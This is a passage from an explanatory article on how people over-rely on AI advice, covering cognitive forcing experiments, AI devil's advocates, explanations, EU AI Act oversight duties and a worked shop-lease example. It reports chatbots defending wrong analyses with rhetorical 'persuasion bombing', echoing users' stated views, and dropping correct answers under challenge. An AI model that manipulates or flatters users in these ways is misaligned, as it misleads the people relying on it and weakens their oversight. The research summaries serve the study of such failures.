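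This could explain why physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial scored slightly higher when they saw GPT-4's analysis first. GPT-4 did well by itself, so the physicians got bad advice less often than Yan's trainees, whose advice was wrong half the time.

### Making people stop and think

Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes the user think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared it with two other forms. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI, which picked out the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them.

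In the ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, participants saw it only after giving their own answer, clicking a button, or waiting 30 seconds. The researchers analysed the three forcing designs as a group, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
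| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still followed nearly half of the wrong suggestions and were no more accurate overall. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if the suggestion appeared immediately and 67% of the time with forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right. By the formula above, it would help only if the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. The five-point loss is a rough figure, but it suggests that forcing may do more harm than good when the AI is very accurate.

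People may also dislike forcing designs. Participants found them more complex, and those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust their system less and want to use it less. On average, though, people were only slightly less keen to use the forcing designs often (3.62 on a five-point scale, against 3.78 for the ordinary designs), and the difference was not statistically significant.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among these people and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient.

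A newer experiment gives less support for making people answer questions about an AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for office tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

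People who checked assumptions missed the fewest errors and people who answered "what if" questions missed the most, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions to answer. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, checking assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than having no questions. Their conclusion that checking assumptions reduces over-reliance therefore depends on comparing it with the "what if" questions. Participants' impressions were again a poor guide, because they thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

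### Asking an AI to disagree

With cognitive forcing, users have to find the flaws in the advice themselves. Another AI could instead point them out by acting as a devil's advocate, which means arguing against a view to test it.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, tested an AI devil's advocate with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, using recommendations from a statistical model that was right about 66% of the time. In most groups, GPT-3.5-turbo played devil's advocate. It challenged either the statistical model's recommendation or the group's majority view, and either asked questions at the start or took part throughout.

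Only the version that took part throughout and challenged the recommendation significantly improved accuracy, by about 0.14 standard deviations. The result was only just significant (p = 0.047), and because the researchers compared four versions with a control group, the gain could easily be due to chance. None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong recommendations.

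Groups with the successful version also had longer discussions. They were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest, and they found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. In some groups GPT-3.5-turbo kept repeating itself, and participants decided to ignore it.

When the owner asks a chatbot to criticise her plan, its role is similar to that of the version that challenged the majority, which made no clear difference. The experiment gives slightly more support to asking one AI to criticise another AI's recommendation.

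Research on human groups also suggests that staged dissent may not work as well as real dissent. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who held a minority view stimulated better thinking than people who were playing devil's advocate. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups looked at evidence on both sides more when members really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. People may argue less persuasively for a view they don't hold, and their listeners may not take them seriously.

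Real disagreement is also evidence in itself. If the owner's accountant thinks the plan is bad, the owner has reason for concern even before hearing why. A chatbot told to object would object to a good plan too, so the owner can learn only from the content of its objections.

Chiang and colleagues hoped that an AI could argue the unpopular side without putting any group member in an awkward position. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) offers some support for this. A junior participant felt less isolated because a chatbot also disagreed with the group, but another participant saw no point in the extra effort if the decision would be the same.

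An AI can also pass on a group member's dissent. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), GPT-4o either raised its own objections or rephrased ones that a dissenting member had sent it privately. Participants often felt less safe and less satisfied when it rephrased a member's objections, even though these were real and anonymous. Neither this study nor Chiang's compared an AI devil's advocate with a person who openly and sincerely disagreed.

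Disagreement has produced its best results with politically slanted assistants. In *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust*, Lai and colleagues (2025) had 2,500 people evaluate information with partisan or neutral versions of GPT-4o. People with partisan assistants performed better, engaged more and showed less bias, especially when they encountered opposing views. However, they underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones. These misjudgements disappeared when people used two assistants with biases on either side of their own view.

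People may be more watchful when an AI has an obvious slant than when its tone is neutral. But the opinionated writing assistants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment moved people towards the position the assistant was slanted to support, so using a single slanted AI to keep people alert is risky. Consulting two AIs with opposite slants seems safer, although an owner's decision about a lease is quite different from a judgement about political information.

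### Explanations and arguments

Users often ask an AI to explain its answer, hoping that a poor explanation will expose a wrong answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. The AI systems were older ones that chose an answer rather than holding a conversation, and were about as accurate as the participants.

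Everyone who had an AI saw its recommendation and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlights on the words in a review that had most influenced the AI. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people with the AI 89%. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

Explanations had more effect on which questions people got right than on how many. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found the AI's mistakes on these reviews easy to spot, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

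Similarly, in an experiment with 457 clinicians that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe, image-based explanations did not significantly protect the clinicians from a biased AI's wrong advice.

One reason, Buçinca and colleagues suggest, may be that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. An explanation also has to be checkable to expose a mistake. The owner can check "the rent would be a fifth of your takings" against her own figures, but she has little to check "areas like this reward early movers" against.

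Asking an AI to defend its answer could make matters worse. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 on a business problem. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) reports that when consultants challenged GPT-4's analysis, the model defended it more forcefully instead of reconsidering it. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* lists appeals to logic, trust and emotion among the tactics, along with large amounts of unrequested data and analysis.

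MIT Sloan quotes one of the researchers, Hila Lifshitz, as saying, "The entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised." That goes too far, because people can check an AI's answer without asking the same AI. An AI should also defend its answer when it is right, so a vigorous defence is not a sign that the answer is wrong.

A defence is informative only if the AI defends right answers better than wrong ones. Suppose the owner thinks an answer has an 80% chance of being right. If the chatbot can convincingly defend 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, hearing a convincing defence should leave her at 80%. If it could convincingly defend only 45% of its wrong answers, hearing one should raise her confidence to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.09), or 89%.

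Models can also abandon a correct answer when challenged, as they sometimes did in Fanous and colleagues' tests. Asking "Are you sure?" can therefore lead a model to defend a mistake confidently or apologise for a correct answer. The owner will learn more by checking a fact in the reply against her bank statements or the lease.

### Wording, confidence and outside evidence

Users can also try to prevent one-sided replies by asking neutral questions. Leung and Urminsky's experiments with broader search results partly support this common advice. A question such as "What affects whether second shops succeed?" should work better than asking for reasons to open one and then trying to discount them.

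Withholding one's own view has less direct support. Chatbots gave more arguments for the side a user had said they favoured, and GPT-4 repeated physicians' diagnoses far more often when given them first. These results show that a stated view changes the reply, but not that people who withhold their view make better decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants stated their leanings and still became more accurate after chatting. A chatbot also can't criticise a plan it hasn't been given, so it makes sense to ask a neutral question first and reveal the plan later.

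Researchers have tested telling people how uncertain an AI is, but have not found a clear benefit. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs warned people when the AI was unsure, but its results did not differ significantly from those of the design without warnings. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also found no significant difference from showing people estimated probabilities. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, everyone who had an AI saw both its recommendation and its confidence, so the effects of the two can't be separated.

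A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Some of Bansal's participants accepted any answer with confidence above a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%, which could work with a calibrated system. But when a chatbot writes that it is 90% sure, the figure is part of the text it generates, and a user with one decision to make can't find out how often answers given with that figure are right.

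Finally, users can look for evidence the AI does not have. This should reduce the risk of counting the same facts twice, but the advice follows from Amin and colleagues' mathematical model rather than an experiment with chatbot users. The owner may also need to spend several mornings counting passers-by or pay someone for an opinion.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, mainly the companies that develop them, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The article does not mention confirmation bias.

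High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants, those that banks use to judge a person's creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement does not cover the owner's conversation with a general chatbot about her shop, but it would cover a system that her bank used to assess her personal credit.

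These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Critics doubt that making people aware of automation bias will do much to prevent it. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier also question the focus on providers, because the bias depends partly on working conditions that providers don't control. Students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions despite a warning, and a course in AI literacy did not fully protect physicians from planted errors, though both measures may have helped a little. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which making doctors think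 as they made a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about biases beforehand.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Skitka's pairs of students, who monitored the instruments together, made about as many errors as students working alone. Separate checks could work better if the second person doesn't know what the first decided.

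Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite research arguing that meaningful oversight takes more than a clinician's presence. The clinician also needs the knowledge and mental space to assess the AI's output, the authority to reject it, and a real opportunity to intervene. Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest that hospitals track how often staff agree with wrong advice, how often they override the system and how long they spend checking. These measures would show whether oversight was working, which a signed training certificate can't. They describe such controls as safeguards that still need testing, since there is little evidence so far that governance processes reduce harm to patients.

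### The shop owner tries again

The owner could start her consultation again using these methods, but the experiments tested individual steps rather than the whole sequence, and Ghosh and colleagues' participants showed no clear benefit from combining two kinds of question. The sequence would be far too much work for a notice about opening hours, but a few evenings seem reasonable for a lease that could cost her £40,000.

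Before opening the chatbot, she lists the costs she can think of and writes down that she expects the second shop to take £100,000 in its first year. Recording her own view first guards against automation bias and is the best-tested step. She also writes that she will put off signing if anyone with the full figures expects takings below £85,000. Setting this limit in advance should make it harder for her to stick to her first answer regardless of what she learns, although this part is only advice.

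She then starts a new chat, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched off, and asks what the owner of a food shop should find out before deciding whether to open another. She doesn't say which way she is leaning. This guards against sycophancy and a search that finds only support for her view. The reply includes insurance, which was missing from her own list, and she notices that it leaves out training new staff, which she had listed. Having both lists helps her avoid errors of omission.

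Next, she gives the chatbot her facts, including the two quiet Saturdays, and asks it to estimate the takings and list what the estimate depends on. It suggests £140,000. Last time she moved her estimate most of the way to this figure. This time she marks each item on the list that she supplied herself, to guard against correlation neglect, which here would mean counting her own facts twice. Only one item on the list is new to her, a plan to build 60 flats nearby. She finds the planning application on the council's website and raises her own estimate to £110,000, instead of averaging it with the chatbot's.

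She opens two more chats and asks one to argue for the second shop and the other against it. This guards against hearing only one side, and Lai and colleagues' results give it some indirect support. She borrows part of her wording from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), which instructed a model to give strong reasons for a rival to the group's favourite, stick to factual differences and not make anything up.

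A chatbot arguing against a shop owner's plan for a second shop claims that it would take customers from her first. She checks the claim against the addresses on her delivery list, because asking the chatbot to defend it might only get her a more persuasive version. She finds that few of her customers live near the new street.

Finally, the owner sends the figures to her accountant without mentioning her own estimate or the chatbot's. This guards against false confirmation, because the accountant can't simply agree with a number she hasn't seen. The accountant expects takings of £80,000, because two of her other clients on that street lost customers when the bank there closed. The owner had written down a minimum of £85,000, so she puts off signing and asks the landlord for another month.
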